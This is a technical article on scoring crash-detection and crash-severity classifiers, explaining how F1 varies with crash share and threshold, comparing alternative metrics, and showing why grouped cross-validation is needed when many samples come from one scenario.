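# F1 scores and cross-validation for crash classifiers: the effects of class balance and clustered scenarios

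## Crash data, classifiers and the scores they are given

A crash classifier is a computer model that sorts driving data into classes. Some classifiers label a short recording from a vehicle's sensors as a crash or not. Others label the record of a crash as severe or not. Developers train such a model on examples with known labels. They often summarise how well it will do on new examples in one number, the F1 score, and estimate that number by cross-validation, which holds back one part of the data at a time for testing. The estimate can be far too high for two separate reasons. Crashes are usually more common in the test data than on the road, and samples from one event can end up in both the training data and the test data.

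*VZCrash* (Bianconcini, Piñeiro Monteagudo and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical detection task. Each sample holds 16 seconds of readings from a dashcam in a commercial vehicle, with 100 acceleration readings a second. The model turns the acceleration trace into a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the model flags a crash. Potholes and trailer docking cause similar jolts, so some negatives are hard to distinguish from crashes. For severity, *Predicting person-level injury severity using crash narratives* (2025) lists the levels that researchers have traditionally predicted, such as fatal, severe, minor and property damage only. Analysts who want a yes-or-no classifier merge these levels into two. In both tasks, the dangerous class is the positive one. Its fraction of all samples is the crash share, written π, which for severity data means the share of severe crashes.

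### Where the data come from

Police reports are the oldest source of crash data. The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), draws a yearly sample from the more than 6 million crashes that police report. According to NHTSA's *Crash Report Sampling System Analytical User's Manual, 2016-2024* (2026), the 2024 files are based on 51,658 reports. Every row comes from a crash, so the files are useful for predicting severity but of little use for detecting crashes. NHTSA also deliberately oversamples some types of crash. Crashes that kill or incapacitate someone in a newer passenger vehicle make up about 0.3% of police-reported crashes, but NHTSA aims for them to make up 4% of the sample. It publishes weights to correct for this and warns of severe bias if analysts treat the file as a simple random sample. A classifier trained and tested on the unweighted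 rows is therefore evaluated on class proportions that depend on NHTSA's sampling choices.

Police files don't record how the vehicles moved, so researchers turn to naturalistic driving studies, which continuously record ordinary people's driving with cameras and sensors in their cars. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest of these, SHRP 2, in which more than 3,500 participants drove about 34 million miles between 2010 and 2013. An algorithm searched the recordings for harsh braking, swerves and similar signs of a crash or near-crash, and reviewers then watched the video to decide what had happened. They confirmed about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes. The researchers also drew about 32,000 random stretches of routine driving, called baselines. In a dataset of only the crashes and baselines, π is about 6%, but that figure depends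 on how many baselines the researchers chose to draw. On the road there was roughly one crash per 17,000 miles, and many of the crashes were slight. *SynSHRP2* (2025), a synthetic dataset built from these recordings, lists 777 minor crashes, 183 crashes serious enough to report to the police, and 6,924 near-crashes.

Commercial fleets yield more crashes. Bianconcini and colleagues gathered 31,090 verified ones from 73,010 vehicles, along with about 158,000 other events, which gives a crash share of 16%. They then did something that few dataset builders do, and collected the harsh driving events of about 123,000 vehicles over 48 hours. Of 735,000 events they confirmed 143 as crashes, or 0.02%. (They reviewed only the 1,000 events that their models ranked highest, so the true count may be somewhat larger.)

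Driving simulators let researchers provoke collisions without hurting anyone. In *MotoSafety*, Shevtekar, Maurya and colleagues (2026) had 51 riders each complete three rides on a motorcycle simulator under different degrees of time pressure. They labelled 21% of the resulting samples as collisions.

The last source of data involves no human driver. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a self-driving model through simulated dangerous situations and trained a second model to predict when the first was at risk of a collision. They labelled a sample positive if the first model's planned path came within one metre of another road user, even without a crash. By design, 50.4% of the simulated samples were positive. Under the same rule, 8.1% of samples from ordinary recorded driving were positive for the same self-driving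 model.

Crashes therefore make up 6% to 50% of the samples in these datasets, compared with 0.02% in the one set that resembles a live stream of events. Developers often raise the share further by oversampling, which means copying or synthesising crash samples to balance the classes.

### One event, many samples

The number of samples in a dataset can be a poor guide to how many separate events it contains.

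Shevtekar and colleagues cut their ride recordings into windows, short stretches that each serve as one sample. Each window lasts 960 milliseconds and overlaps the next by half, so nearly every instant falls into two windows. One collision fills several windows because the impact, the slide and the aftermath all count as part of it. This produced 129,209 windows, of which some 27,000 carry the collision label. These collision windows provide less evidence than the same number of separate collisions would, because they come from only 153 rides, an average of about 177 per ride, and from 51 people.

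One crash can produce several police records. NHTSA keeps separate files with one record per crash, one per vehicle and one per person, and state databases have a similar structure, as *Adapting a Large Language Model Crash-Severity Pipeline to Tennessee* (2026) notes. A two-car collision with five people gives one row in the crash file, two in the vehicle file and five in the person file. The five people share the same weather, road, hour and collision, and their injuries are likely to be related too.

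The number of simulated scenarios has no natural limit. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) distinguishes a logical scenario, which gives a range for each parameter, from a concrete scenario, which fixes a value for each. For example, the logical scenario "a car cuts in, leaving a gap of 5 to 30 metres" includes a concrete scenario with a gap of 12 metres. A developer can generate any number of concrete scenarios from a continuous range, and *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) describes the usual practice as sampling from the ranges. Xiong and colleagues started from 14 recorded scenes, ran 2,439 simulations and obtained 28,025 samples, about 2,000 per scene.

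A scenario is one driving situation, real or simulated, that yields several samples. A group is any set of samples with a common source, such as a scenario, driver, recording or crash. Groups can nest (windows within rides, rides within riders), so an analyst has to decide which level matters.

Most published scores count samples. One way to avoid the multiplication is to use an event-level score, which counts each event once however many windows it fills. Xiong and colleagues computed one on their recorded driving data. They joined each unbroken run of positive moments into one episode, and counted the episode as detected if an alarm came between three seconds before its start and its end. Fifty minutes of driving then contained only 67 to 115 episodes, depending on the self-driving model.

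### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

A classifier with two classes can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. True positives (TP) are crashes that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are crashes that it misses. False positives (FP) are non-crashes that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are non-crashes that it leaves alone. The table of these four counts is the confusion matrix, and all the usual scores come from it:

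$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Recall is the fraction of crashes that the classifier flags, and precision is the fraction of flagged samples that are crashes. The false positive rate, FP/(FP+TN), is the fraction of non-crashes that it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

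F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. When crashes are rare, a classifier that flags every case has a low F1 because its precision is poor, even though its recall is perfect.

The 735,000 fleet events make a good test of these scores. Bianconcini and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each detected 108 of the 143 crashes, then counted the false alarms. The classifiers included a rule based only on peak acceleration and a neural network trained on their full training set. The F1 and accuracy figures below are calculated from their counts, and the first row adds a "classifier" that never flags anything.

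| Classifier | TP | FN | FP | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 143 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0 | 99.98% |
| Peak-acceleration rule | 108 | 35 | 780 | 12% | 76% | 0.21 | 99.89% |
| Neural network | 108 | 35 | 10 | 92% | 76% | 0.83 | 99.99% |

By accuracy, doing nothing beats the acceleration rule, and the neural network is barely distinguishable from either. The reason is visible if one rewrites accuracy as

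$$\text{accuracy}=\pi\cdot\text{recall}+(1-\pi)\cdot(1-\text{false positive rate}).$$

When the crash share π is 0.0002, recall has a weight of 0.0002 in accuracy, so missing every crash lowers accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. F1 excludes true negatives, so the hundreds of thousands of easy non-crashes don't raise it, and it separates the three classifiers clearly. But F1 does include false positives, which increase with the number of non-crashes, so the same classifier gets a different F1 when the crash share changes.

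In severity studies with more than two classes, each class has its own F1. Macro F1 averages these scores with equal weight, while weighted F1 weights each class by its size. Common classes therefore dominate weighted F1, as they do accuracy, and *Adapting a Large Language Model Crash-Severity Pipeline to Tennessee* warns that a model can score high on either measure while doing badly on fatal and serious-injury crashes. Plain "F1" means the F1 of the crash class alone.

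### Cross-validation

All these scores need test data that the model did not train on, and crash data are often too scarce to lock a large part away. In k-fold cross-validation every sample serves for both purposes, at different times. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, the user guide of a widely used Python library, gives the basic procedure:

1. Divide the samples into k parts of about equal size, called folds. Five or ten is usual.
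2. Set one fold aside and train a model on the other k − 1.
3. Let that model label the fold set aside, and compute the score.
4. Repeat with a fresh model until each fold has been the test fold once.
5. Average the k scores.

Averaging the F1 scores of the folds gives the fold-averaged F1. Adding up the TP, FP and FN of all folds and computing F1 once gives the pooled F1. With folds of equal size, the two methods give the same accuracy but generally different F1 scores, because the denominator of F1 varies from fold to fold.

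The more consequential choice in the first step is how to assign samples to folds. The simplest method is a sample-level split, which assigns each sample at random and ignores its group. When crashes are rare, some folds may get hardly any by chance. A stratified split prevents this by keeping the crash share about equal in every fold. The scikit-learn guide gives an example with 45 samples of one class followed by 5 of another. Cutting the list into three consecutive folds puts all five rare samples in the last fold, while stratifying splits them two, two and one.

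A grouped split keeps each group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data to prevent leakage, which is the use in training of information that would not be available when the model is deployed. If half the windows from a collision are in the training data and the other half are in the test data, the similarity between them tends to raise the score.

A stratified split uses only the label of each sample, so it can scatter the windows of one collision across all the folds. This mistake is easy to make because scikit-learn stratifies by default when a user cross-validates a classifier with a given number of folds, and it keeps groups of samples, such as the windows of one collision, together only on request. A stratified grouped split keeps each group in a single fold and balances the classes as well as the groups allow.

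### A running example

For example, an invented dataset has 100 scenarios of 20 windows each, or 2,000 windows. Ten scenarios end in a crash, and all their windows are labelled as crashes, so 200 windows are positive and π is 10%. A classifier that flags no windows is 90% accurate on this dataset.

The more alike the windows within a scenario are, the less information the 200 positive windows provide. The within-group correlation, ρ, measures this similarity from 0 to 1. At 0, two windows from the same scenario are no more alike than windows from different scenarios. At 1, they are identical, and the dataset contains ten crash samples, each repeated 20 times.

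Suppose an analyst uses five folds. A stratified sample-level split gives each fold 400 windows, 40 of them crashes. A typical scenario has about four windows in the test fold and the other sixteen in training, so the model has almost always trained on other moments of the crashes it is tested on. A grouped split gives each fold 20 whole scenarios. If the analyst assigns scenarios to folds at random, there is about a 43% chance that at least one fold gets no crashes, so stratifying still matters. A stratified grouped split puts two crash scenarios in each fold, which again gives 40 crash windows out of 400. These class counts are the same as in the sample-level split, so a reader cannot tell from them which split the analyst used.

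The sample-level split estimates how well the classifier does on new moments of scenarios in its training data, while the grouped split estimates how well it does on new scenarios ("unseen groups" in scikit-learn's terms). Shevtekar and colleagues wanted to test performance on new riders, so they kept all three rides of each rider on the same side of the split. Xiong and colleagues wanted to test performance on new scenes. Some of their scenes appear in several types of dangerous situation, so keeping each simulation run whole would not have been enough, and they held out each scene with all its runs.

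The first question is occasionally the right one, for instance when filling in missing labels within recordings that reviewers have already partly labelled. The second is the one to answer when a detector has to recognise future crashes.

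## How F1 depends on the share of crashes, the threshold and the costs

Holding out whole scenarios makes the test scenarios new to the classifier, but it does nothing about how many of them contain crashes. F1 depends heavily on that share, and the dependence has an exact form. Among n samples, nπ are crashes and n(1 − π) are not. Write TPR for recall (the true positive rate) and FPR for the false positive rate. The classifier then produces these counts:

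$$TP=n\pi\cdot TPR\qquad FN=n\pi(1-TPR)\qquad FP=n(1-\pi)\cdot FPR$$

Substituting them into F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) and dividing top and bottom by nπ gives

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TPR}{1+TPR+FPR\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}}$$

Li (2024) derives an equivalent formula in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*. The crash share appears only in (1 − π)/π, the number of non-crashes per crash. This ratio is 1 when half the samples are crashes and 999 when one in a thousand is. It multiplies the false positive rate, so a rate that barely lowers F1 on a balanced test set can lower it sharply on the road, where crashes are rare.

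A classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 gets the following scores.

| Crash share | Precision | False alarms per detected crash | F1 | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 6.2 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 62 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

Only the crash share changes from row to row. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, work through the 1% case with counts. Among 10,000 cases, the classifier catches 80 of the 100 positives but also flags 5% of the 9,900 negatives, which gives 495 false alarms and an F1 of 0.237.

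When a classifier flags every sample, recall and FPR are both 1 and the formula reduces to 2π/(1 + π). This gives a baseline for judging published scores. In the simulations of Xiong and colleagues, where 50.4% of samples were positive, flagging everything would score 0.67. In the motorcycle rides of Shevtekar and colleagues, where 21% were positive, it would score 0.35. An F1 of 0.6 would therefore be worse than flagging everything on the simulations but clearly better than guessing on the rides.

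A high crash share can also hide large differences between classifiers. On the fleet events, where π was 0.02%, the peak-acceleration rule and the neural network had the same recall (76%) but F1 scores of 0.21 and 0.83, because their false positive rates were about 0.1% and 0.001%. Put those rates into the formula with π = 16%, the share in the main dataset of Bianconcini and colleagues, and both classifiers come out at 0.86. (This assumes that the non-crashes are equally hard in both sets, which they may well not be.)

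The crash share can change which of two classifiers has the higher F1. Compare the classifier in the table with a more cautious one that has a recall (TPR) of 0.30 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.01. At a crash share of 50%, the cautious one has an F1 of 0.46, against 0.86 for the one in the table. At 0.1% it has the higher F1, 0.05 against 0.03, and the two are equal at about 1.4%. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, prove more generally that as the crash share π approaches zero, F1 ranks classifiers as precision does and recall stops mattering. For a given π, F1 ranks classifiers by TPR/(FPR + π/(1 − π)), so recall stops mattering only when π is small compared with the FPR. The fleet's neural network had an FPR well below π, so recall still mattered there.

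### Recalculating F1 for a stated crash share

*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) describes how test sets end up with too many positives. Dataset builders keep every rare case and discard many of the common ones, which may be reasonable for training but makes precision and F1 too optimistic in testing. Precision changes with the class mix, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) sets out, but recall and the false positive rate don't, because each is computed from a single class. An analyst can therefore correct the problem by measuring recall and the false positive rate on one test set and using them to compute F1 for any other crash share.

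Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, do this by giving each false positive a weight. To move from the test share π to a chosen share π₀, the analyst computes

$$w=\frac{\pi(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0(1-\pi)}\qquad F_1(\pi_0)=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+w\cdot FP+FN}$$

The invented dataset has 2,000 windows, 200 of them crashes. With a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05, the classifier has 160 true positives, 40 false negatives and 90 false positives, so F1 is 0.71. For a road where π₀ is 0.1%, w is 111, so the 90 false positives count as 9,990 and F1 drops to 0.03, as in the table.

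An older method is to discard test samples at random until crashes make up the desired share. A single draw may remove more hard examples than easy ones, so people repeat the draw many times and average the results. On a set of credit card transactions with 0.17% fraud, Siblini and colleagues found that the formula gave almost the same result as the average of 1,000 draws.

A recalculated F1 is hard to interpret unless its π₀ is reported. For predicting performance in deployment, Siblini and colleagues recommend the lowest share that the operator expects, since this gives the worst case. A share of 50% is not a neutral choice. On four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, scores recalculated for 50% ranked models more like the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the class mix, than like the original scores. Other users choose π₀ for comparability. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen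 and Hansen (2026) chose 0.1%, after some manual tuning, to compare labels of very different frequency.

The weight also magnifies random variation in the number of false alarms. If the classifier above had raised no false alarms on the 1,800 non-crash windows, its F1 would be 0.89 for a road where 0.1% of windows contain a crash. With one false alarm it would be 0.68, and with two, 0.55. A test set of this size is therefore too small to estimate F1 reliably at realistic crash shares.

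### When the non-crashes are easier or harder than on the road

Both the table and the recalculation assume that the test set and deployment differ only in the proportion of crashes. Within each class, the test cases must resemble those in deployment. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) states the same assumption for medical images and excludes changes in how a disease appears or how a clinic takes the image. In driving data, the assumption is most likely to fail for non-crashes, because somebody has to choose which ones to include.

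The mix of non-crash windows in the test set can greatly change the predicted F1, even when the crash share and the formula are right. Suppose a hypothetical detector has a recall of 0.80, flags 0.1% of windows from smooth driving, and flags 10% of windows with a jolt such as a pothole. On the road, 1% of non-crash windows contain a jolt, so the overall FPR is about 0.2%. At a crash share of 0.1%, the true F1 is 0.42. An analyst whose test negatives all come from smooth driving measures an FPR of 0.1% and, after correcting for the crash share, predicts an F1 of 0.57. An analyst who fills half the test negatives with jolts measures an FPR of about 5% and, after the same correction, predicts an F1 of 0.03.

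Real datasets can understate or overstate the FPR. One made of SHRP 2 crashes and random baselines understates it by leaving out near-crashes, which are probably the most likely source of false alarms. One made of harsh driving events overstates it. Measuring the FPR separately for each kind of non-crash and weighting the results by how common each kind is on the road corrects these biases, but it requires a sample of ordinary driving. Recall can also differ between datasets. Many SHRP 2 crashes were minor, and a detector may well catch a larger share of the crashes in a test set that contains only severe ones.

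### Measured errors

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, had an unusually clean way to check the arithmetic on real data, though the data come from finance. Their detector scans the price of a stock-index future for sudden jumps, which it takes to be official economic announcements. Official calendars show which of the jumps it flagged really coincided with one. They ran the same detector on three pools of dates:

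| Pool | Dates | Share with an announcement | Flagged | Genuine | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting days | 140 | 100% | 126 | 126 | 1.00 |
| First Fridays (jobs reports) | 200 | 82% | 122 | 111 | 0.91 |
| Business days 6–16 (inflation reports) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 0.18 |

F1, calculated from these counts, falls from 0.95 to 0.78 to 0.29. Averaging the detector's precision on the meeting days and first Fridays would have predicted a precision of 0.955 on the inflation dates, 422% above the measured 0.183. Bayes' rule, which is the precision part of the F1 formula, gave 0.177, which is 3.3% too low.

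The 3.3% makes the correction look slightly better than it would in practice, because Huang and colleagues used the recall they measured on the inflation dates themselves, about 66%, which nobody would know in advance. Recall on the two validation pools was 90% and 68%. With the average of those two, the same formula gives a precision of about 0.20, which is still a far better estimate than 0.955. They also derived the false positive rate mathematically from the detector's rule. They could hardly have measured it in validation, because the meeting days contained no non-events and the first Fridays only 36. A crash-detection test set made up mostly of positives likewise provides very little information about false alarms.

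Godau and colleagues measured the effect of class balance on F1. They trained neural networks on 30 medical image tasks and scored each network first on a test set with equal classes, then on a held-out set from which they had removed images to make some classes rarer. F1 changed by up to 0.46 and accuracy by up to 0.18. They removed the images at random, so each class looked the same throughout and the changes in score came from the class mix. The shift was mild by the standards of crash detection. The most common class was at most ten times as common as the rarest, which for two classes means a positive share of about 9%.

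### The threshold that maximises F1

Most crash classifiers output a score, and developers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, if the scores are calibrated probabilities (so that 30% of the samples scored 0.3 are crashes), this threshold is half the highest F1 that the classifier can reach.

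F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and its denominator equals the number of crashes plus the number of flagged samples. Flagging one more sample, with crash probability s, adds 2s to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator. This raises the fraction only if 2s is greater than the current F1, which means s must be above F1/2.

The threshold can therefore never exceed 0.5, and it falls as the classifier gets worse. A classifier that can reach an F1 of 0.80 should flag every window with a probability of at least 0.40, while one that can reach only 0.10 should flag every window from 0.05 upwards. The decision about one window also depends on the rest of the data. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the F1-maximising rule flags a sample with a probability of 0.1 if that is the highest probability in the batch. If all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the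 threshold is 1/3 and the rule does not flag the sample.

Suppose a classifier has learned nothing and gives every sample the probability π. Flagging every sample yields an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). The best threshold is half of that, π/(1 + π), which is always below π, so this classifier, tuned for F1, would flag every sample, however rare crashes are. Lipton and colleagues found a milder version of this in a system that assigns 26,853 subject labels to medical articles. For rare labels whose useful features had been lost, maximising the average F1 over labels meant predicting those labels often.

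If a missed crash costs r times as much as a false alarm, expected cost is lowest when the classifier flags every sample whose crash probability exceeds 1/(1 + r). This threshold doesn't depend on how good the classifier is, whereas the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best achievable F1. The two are equal when r = 2/F1 − 1, so a developer who maximises F1 implicitly accepts that value of r. With a best F1 of 0.80, a missed crash counts as much as 1.5 false alarms, and with a best F1 of 0.10 it counts as much as 19. There is no reason for the cost of a crash to depend on the quality of the classifier.

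Baygin and colleagues put numbers on the mismatch. In their constructed test set of 2,000 cases, 10% of them positive, a missed positive costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. The F1-maximising threshold misses 44 of the 200 positives and raises 67 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.74 and a cost of 473.5 per 1,000 cases. A threshold chosen to give at least 95% recall misses 10 and raises 348 false alarms. Its F1 is only 0.52, but its cost is 274. Of the five thresholds they compared, the one with the highest F1 was the most expensive. (It was also at 0.568, which Lipton's result rules out for calibrated probabilities, so the scores in this example evidently overstate the risk. Crash classifiers trained on oversampled data tend to have the same fault.)

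Godau and colleagues tuned thresholds on test sets with equal classes and found that these thresholds were no longer the best once the class mix changed.

### The dispute over F1

F1 comes from information retrieval, where it doesn't matter how many irrelevant documents a search engine correctly leaves out. Much of the argument over F1 is about whether the same is true of classification.

Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, argues that the F-measure mostly fails as a measure and that some other measure is always better. One complaint is that true negatives have no effect on F1. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives, where F1 is 0.90 whether the classifier also gets 10,000 negatives right or none. The FPR appears in the F1 formula, but extra true negatives lower the FPR and raise (1 − π)/π, and the two changes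 cancel.

Powers also objects that guessing can produce a high F1. The word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time, so a program that always guesses "noun" has a recall of 100%, a precision of 90% and an F1 of 0.95. According to Powers, developers of language software raised their scores by replacing statistical methods with such guesses. Crashes are rare on the road, so always guessing "crash" gives an F1 close to zero there, but the objection does apply to a balanced test set, where the same guess scores 0.67. Powers prefers informedness, which is recall minus the false positive rate and is zero for guessing, whatever the share of crashes.

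*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues similarly for the mean of recall and (1 − FPR), which always ranks classifiers in the same order as informedness. It considers software that grades the output of language models to estimate how common a behaviour is. Errors on either class distort that estimate, so a measure that leaves out true negatives is poorly suited to the task.

Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, find little theoretical justification for the harmonic mean. They accept F1 where the uninteresting class is so large that accuracy is a poor guide, but consider it inappropriate where both classes matter. In an earlier paper, *F∗: An Interpretable Transformation of the F-Measure*, Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) make F1 easier to interpret by converting it into F1/(2 − F1), which equals TP/(TP + FP + FN). This is the number of crashes the classifier flags,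 divided by the number of samples that are crashes, flagged or both. An F1 of 0.80 becomes 0.67. The converted score ranks classifiers in the same order as F1 and still depends on π.

By their criterion, F1 is defensible for crash detection, because correctly classifying another hour of crash-free motorway driving matters little. F1 is harder to defend for classifying severity, because the negatives are crashes too. An emergency service deciding where to send its ambulances needs to know how often the model classifies minor crashes correctly.

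The objection about costs applies in both cases. Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, point out that F1 treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. On five cybersecurity datasets, they chose thresholds by minimising cost instead of maximising F1, which lowered the cost by 49% on average when the two errors had unequal costs. Some reduction was guaranteed, at least on the data used to choose the threshold, so its size is the more informative result. A similar effect seems likely for crashes, where the costs are at least as unequal.

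Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, finds a further oddity by rewriting F1 as

$$1-F_1=\frac{FN+FP}{\text{crashes}+\text{flagged samples}}$$

If two classifiers make the same number of errors, the one that flags more samples gets the higher F1. With 100 crashes, for example, a classifier with 50 misses and 50 false alarms scores 0.50, and one with 10 misses and 90 false alarms scores 0.64. Someone who cares more about misses may prefer this ranking, but Ferrer thinks they should state the cost of a miss explicitly rather than rely on a side effect of F1's denominator.

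### Alternatives to F1

Some proposed replacements for F1 also change with the crash share. The next table uses the same classifier, with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05.

| Crash share | F1 | F2 | Matthews coefficient | Informedness | Normalised expected cost (miss = 20 false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 4.05 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
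| 1% | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 2.70 |

F2 is one of the F-beta scores, which generalise F1 by treating recall as β times as important as precision. F2 still falls, but less than F1. Choosing β is also awkward. Piérard and colleagues looked for the β whose ranking of classifiers lies midway between the rankings by precision and by recall. For 16 entries in a medical imaging contest it was 0.43, and they conclude that F1 is rarely the best compromise. Their midpoint doesn't depend on how harmful each kind of error is, so it is little help in choosing β when misses are known to be worse.

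The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the true and predicted labels. It uses all four counts in the confusion matrix and stays the same if one swaps the two classes, so it avoids two of the criticisms of F1. But it still changes with prevalence, by up to 0.32 in the study by Godau and colleagues.

Expected cost needs two inputs that F1 does not: the crash share in deployment and r, the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. Ferrer divides the result by the cost of the cheaper trivial policy, which is either to flag everything or to flag nothing:

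$$\text{normalised cost}=\frac{r\pi(1-TPR)+(1-\pi)FPR}{\min(r\pi,\;1-\pi)}$$

A value above 1 means that the trivial policy costs less than the classifier. With r = 20, this is true of the example classifier at both ends of the table. At a crash share of 50% its F1 is 0.86, but flagging everything would cost about a quarter as much. At 0.1%, switching the detector off would cost less. The classifier costs less than the trivial policy in the middle rows, including the one where its F1 is 0.24. A developer could improve the outer rows by moving the threshold, and a high cost is a sign that this is necessary. One weakness of expected cost is that few people can say what a missed crash costs, so it makes sense to report the result for a range of r. Like recalculated F1, expected cost also assumes that each class looks the same in deployment.

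ROC and precision-recall curves show performance at every threshold, so they don't require choosing one. A ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the area under it is the probability that a random crash scores higher than a random non-crash. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Baygin and colleagues scored 100 positives and 100 negatives, then repeated each negative 99 times to lower the positive share to 1%. The ROC area stayed at 0.866, while average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve, fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

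Researchers disagree about which curve suits rare events. Li compared 18 measures over 156 simulated scenarios and found that ROC area varied least with prevalence and ranked models most consistently. But ROC area is stable because it ignores the class mix, so a model can have a high ROC area and still raise too many false alarms to be usable. At an FPR of 5%, a detector run on the 735,000 fleet events would have raised nearly 37,000 false alarms in 48 hours, during which there were 143 crashes. Many researchers prefer precision-recall curves for this reason. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rejects the common claim that precision-recall curves are generally better when classes are unequal. It shows that the area under the precision-recall curve can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more frequent. In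 crash data, that could mean favouring a model that improves on dangerous junctions over one that improves on quiet roads.

Recall at a fixed false alarm rate can be calculated without a crash share or a cost ratio. The operator decides how many false alarms are tolerable, the developer sets the threshold to meet that limit, and the score is the fraction of crashes that the detector catches. The limit should be stated as a number of false alarms over a period of driving, not only as a percentage, because, as Marwah and colleagues note, a false positive rate (FPR) that sounds low may still be too high when the base rate is low. A detector that scores one window a second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, so an FPR of 5% means about 180 false alarms an hour. One false alarm per 100 hours requires an FPR of about 0.0003%, and measuring a rate that low takes many hundreds of hours of ordinary driving.

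## Why related samples make cross-validation optimistic

The formulas for F1 use recall and the false positive rate, which analysts usually estimate by cross-validation. Both estimates are too optimistic if samples from the same scenario appear in both the training and test folds. Recalculating F1 for a realistic crash share doesn't correct this, because the calculation uses the same two estimates.

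Standard cross-validation assumes that samples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they all come from one distribution and that knowing one reveals nothing about another. If that holds, a randomly chosen fold is representative of future data. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, note that models are usually trained under the same assumption, and that even an approximately independent sample is very hard to obtain for data as complex as a car's sensor readings. Windows cut from one recording violate the assumption because they share a driver, a vehicle, a road and often a label.

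Cross-validation does not strictly need independent samples, though. Yuval and Rosset (2025) prove in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* that the estimate is unbiased whenever test samples relate to the training data in the same way as samples in deployment will. Shuffling makes the samples interchangeable, so each one has the same joint distribution with the folds used for training. If a new sample also has that joint distribution, its expected error is the same, for any model and any error measure that averages over samples. The bias therefore comes from a mismatch between test and deployment samples, not from correlation itself. Under a sample-level split, the training data includes other windows from a test window's scenario, but it will include none from the scenario of a future crash.

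### A model that only memorises

In the invented dataset, ten of the 100 scenarios are crashes and each scenario has 20 windows. Suppose a model learns nothing about crashes but stores every training window with its label and a fingerprint of its scenario, such as the vibration pattern of one particular car. For each test window, it copies the label of a stored window with the same fingerprint. If there is none, it flags the test window with 10% probability.

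Under a sample-level five-fold split, a test window lacks a sibling in training only if all 19 siblings landed in its own fold, and the chance of that is below one in a trillion. The model flags all 200 crash windows and nothing else, so its F1 is effectively 1.0. Because its false positive rate is zero, F1 stays at 1.0 for any crash share used in the formula. Under a grouped split, no test window has a sibling in training. The model then flags about 20 of the 200 crash windows and 180 of the 1,800 others, which gives an F1 of 40/(40 + 180 + 180) = 0.10, compared with 0.18 for flagging every window.

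A model can use ordinary features to recognise the person a sample came from. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical test for Parkinson's disease based on walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2, and each person contributes ten measurements. A model trained on nine of a person's measurements will label the tenth correctly because nobody else walks at that speed, so a sample-level split gives 100% accuracy. Holding out each person in turn reduces accuracy to about 50%, because the slow healthy person resembles a patient and the fast patient resembles a healthy person.

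Yuval and Rosset also give a formula for the bias. Let w be the covariance between predicted and true labels in cross-validation, minus the same covariance in deployment. Then, on average,

$$TPR=TPR_{cv}-\frac{w}{\pi}\qquad FPR=FPR_{cv}+\frac{w}{1-\pi}$$

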